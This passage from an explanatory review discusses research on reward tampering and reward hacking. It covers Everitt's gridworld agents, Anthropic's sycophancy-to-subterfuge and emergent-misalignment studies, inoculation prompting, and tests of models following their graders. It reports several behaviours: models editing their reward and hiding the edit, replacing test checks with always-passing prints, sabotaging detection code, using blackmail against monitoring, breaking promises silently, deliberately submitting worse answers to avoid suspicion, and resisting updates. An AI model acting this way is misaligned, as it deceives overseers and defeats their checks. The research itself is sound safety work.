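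An agent that ignores later changes to its reward function doesn't have that motive, but it also has no motive to guard the function against accidents or strangers. It can waste effort too, for example by pushing rocks into the goal and then having to clear them out after a correction. Everitt and colleagues leave the choice to the designer, depending on whether it matters more to protect the function or to be able to correct it.

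The agents in the last two rows can plan for a correction before it comes. The agent in the second-to-last row is close to value reinforcement learning because it treats feedback as evidence about the goal. Its remaining incentive is to obtain better information, which is usually desirable, but according to the paper, such an agent might forcefully interrogate its user. It may also dismiss a genuine correction if its assumptions about how users behave are wrong. The agent in the last row can ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

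All these results assume the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read it, an agent might change its reward function to convince them that it would cooperate.

False inputs are a separate problem. In another version of the grid, the agent can add pictures of diamonds to its own view, as if taping them to its camera lens. Its current reward function counts the diamonds in view, so fake ones score as highly as real ones. Byrnes describes a similar case in which an AI is supposed to improve a person's fitness and its reward depends on the steps recorded by a wearable tracker. The AI could increase its reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker, without improving the person's fitness.

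Everitt and colleagues adapt Hibbard's proposal and compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that saw the real diamonds before it covered its lens can still believe correctly where they are. But this works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. One predictive model might store 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresaw this could have a reason to resist updates to its model of the world, as well as to its reward function.

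The guarantees also describe what an algorithm is set up to optimise. Everitt and colleagues leave aside the possibility that a trained network learns to pursue something else. Developers do not write a language model's goals into it as a formula, so researchers have to infer them from its behaviour.

### From flattery to reward tampering

In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues tested whether a model that learns small ways of cheating will go on to tamper with its reward. They used a series of environments, each of which rewarded a more serious form of gaming than the one before. Early ones rewarded agreement with a user's political views. A later one let the model alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished. The last environment, which the researchers never used for training, gave the model access to a version of its own code, in which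 it could raise its reward.

After the series, the model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 137 in 100,000) and hid the edit in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful made no attempt in 100,000 trials, so its true rate is probably below 3 in 100,000. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, so the earlier training in cheating evidently carried over.

Training the model not to flatter users substantially reduced the tampering but did not end it. Standard harmlessness training made no significant difference. The conditions favoured tampering, because the researchers had rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training and given it a hidden scratchpad for planning. Even so, the model left its reward alone in more than 99.8% of trials. This is hard to reconcile with a settled desire for reward, since an agent that wanted reward for its own sake and understood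 the opportunity should have tampered far more often.

Later systems tamper more readily when training rewards them for it. In the test environment of *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a coding model can write to the program that checks its work, and after training it replaces the checks with print statements that always pass. Tampering was rare in Denison's experiment, but that is weak evidence about a model that practises tampering during training.

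A single test of two related models also suggests that reinforcement learning encourages cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites this test of tool use, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for reward hacking as a route to loss of control "weakly plausible". The label means that the evidence points towards a risk but has significant weaknesses, and it is not an estimate of probability. They based the rating on Denison's study and one by Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues on reasoning models that exploited loopholes. They accepted that Denison's model had generalised from gaming to tampering, but doubted that a series of environments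 like the study's would arise naturally. In Bondarenko's study, they criticised the prompting and the limited variety of prompts.

The review's search for studies ended in August 2025, so its rating doesn't account for the larger experiments that followed. The review also selected studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results.

### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

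In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that learned to cheat in coding environments taken from the company's production training. The researchers first introduced a model to three ways to pass tests without solving the problem. It could end the test program early with a success signal, return an object that registered as equal to any correct answer, or alter the test reports. The model then learned to use these tricks through reinforcement learning.

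As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training with human feedback restored good behaviour in chat-like tests, but the model still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent.

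Changing one line of the training prompt to present reward hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though the model still hacked in over 99% of cases. The model earned reward for much the same cheating in both conditions, so reward for cheating cannot by itself explain the wider change. One reading is that training strengthened the way the model represented its cheating, which was as breaking a rule in one condition and as following an unusual instruction in the other. This reading fits Turner's account of reward better than the idea that the model simply learned to seek more reward.

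In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both findings with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. They then averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague. Models that learned to hack without inoculation became more misaligned. Inoculated models hacked just as much but scored about the same as models that never learned to hack. In a separate replication, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation, so its effect may depend on the model and the set-up.

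Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. After reinforcement learning, however, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, while five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Some misalignment had appeared in the blackmail test even before reinforcement learning.

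Documents did steer the model when they linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions. Models that learned to hack then adopted those positions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one. The more troubling result for the question of goals is that a model could report a harmless view of cheating, and be sincere by every test they used, while later training took it in a harmful direction.

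Inoculation may also hide misalignment instead of removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues warn in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that common remedies can leave misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. A model could then pass an ordinary safety test but misbehave when a prompt contains the right cue, much like the MoneyWorld model with its dashboard.

Hu and colleagues trained four open models with prompts that ranged from requesting reward hacking to prohibiting it. Prohibitions delayed and reduced reward hacking but did not prevent it. When the researchers questioned one of the models, it still recognised the tricks as reward hacks but no longer applied that label to its own use of them, which it described as a way of preventing reward hacking.

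*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* proposes a general explanation for how small shortcuts could lead to wider misconduct. A model that exploits several flawed measures may learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. It could then try to satisfy the evaluator even where the original shortcuts would not work. Testing this explanation requires a way to change only the model's beliefs about its evaluator.

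### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Højmark and colleagues developed a test that tries to isolate the effect of a model's beliefs about its grader. They train two copies of a model on matching sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers one kind of behaviour and the users or developers prefer the opposite. The other set reverses these preferences. The preferences have to conflict because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it, and follow it to help them.

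They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, but the work turns out to be impossible without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
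| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early version and multiplied them by about 68 for the late version. In one example, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, but reasoned that its responses were usually graded on passing tests. It made the promise, broke it and did not tell the user. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, produced a similar pattern.

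Across 14 sets of tasks with conflicting preferences about coding style, later versions of o3 increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users, developers or European law. Their choices changed much less from version to version when the conflict was between any two of the other three. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to its grader in particular, not to authority in general.

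Reward hacking had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models it had trained to pass tests by editing the test files. The trained gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The trained Kimi K2.5 shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for its original. The invented documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the models appear to have learned something broader than those tricks.

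The evidence for growth during training comes from one training run of one model family. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents repeatedly before the method worked, so a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret. Training on the documents might have changed more than the intended beliefs. However, when the researchers deliberately trained models to please users, developers or graders, the method mostly identified the right target, although it did less well with the model trained to please users.

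Anthropic also found traces of grader awareness in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. An early version of Claude Mythos gained access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

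An agent can earn reward without representing it, as Turner claims, but some trained models now represent their graders and act on what they believe about them. These measurements do not distinguish a terminal reward-seeker from an instrumental one, because both follow the grader as long as the grader matters to their goals. They also do not demonstrate the case Turner doubts, in which an agent abandons its task for reward. The late version of o3 broke its promise in order to finish the work, and in the style tests it wrote code whichever preference it followed. Neither test offered it a reward for leaving the task undone.
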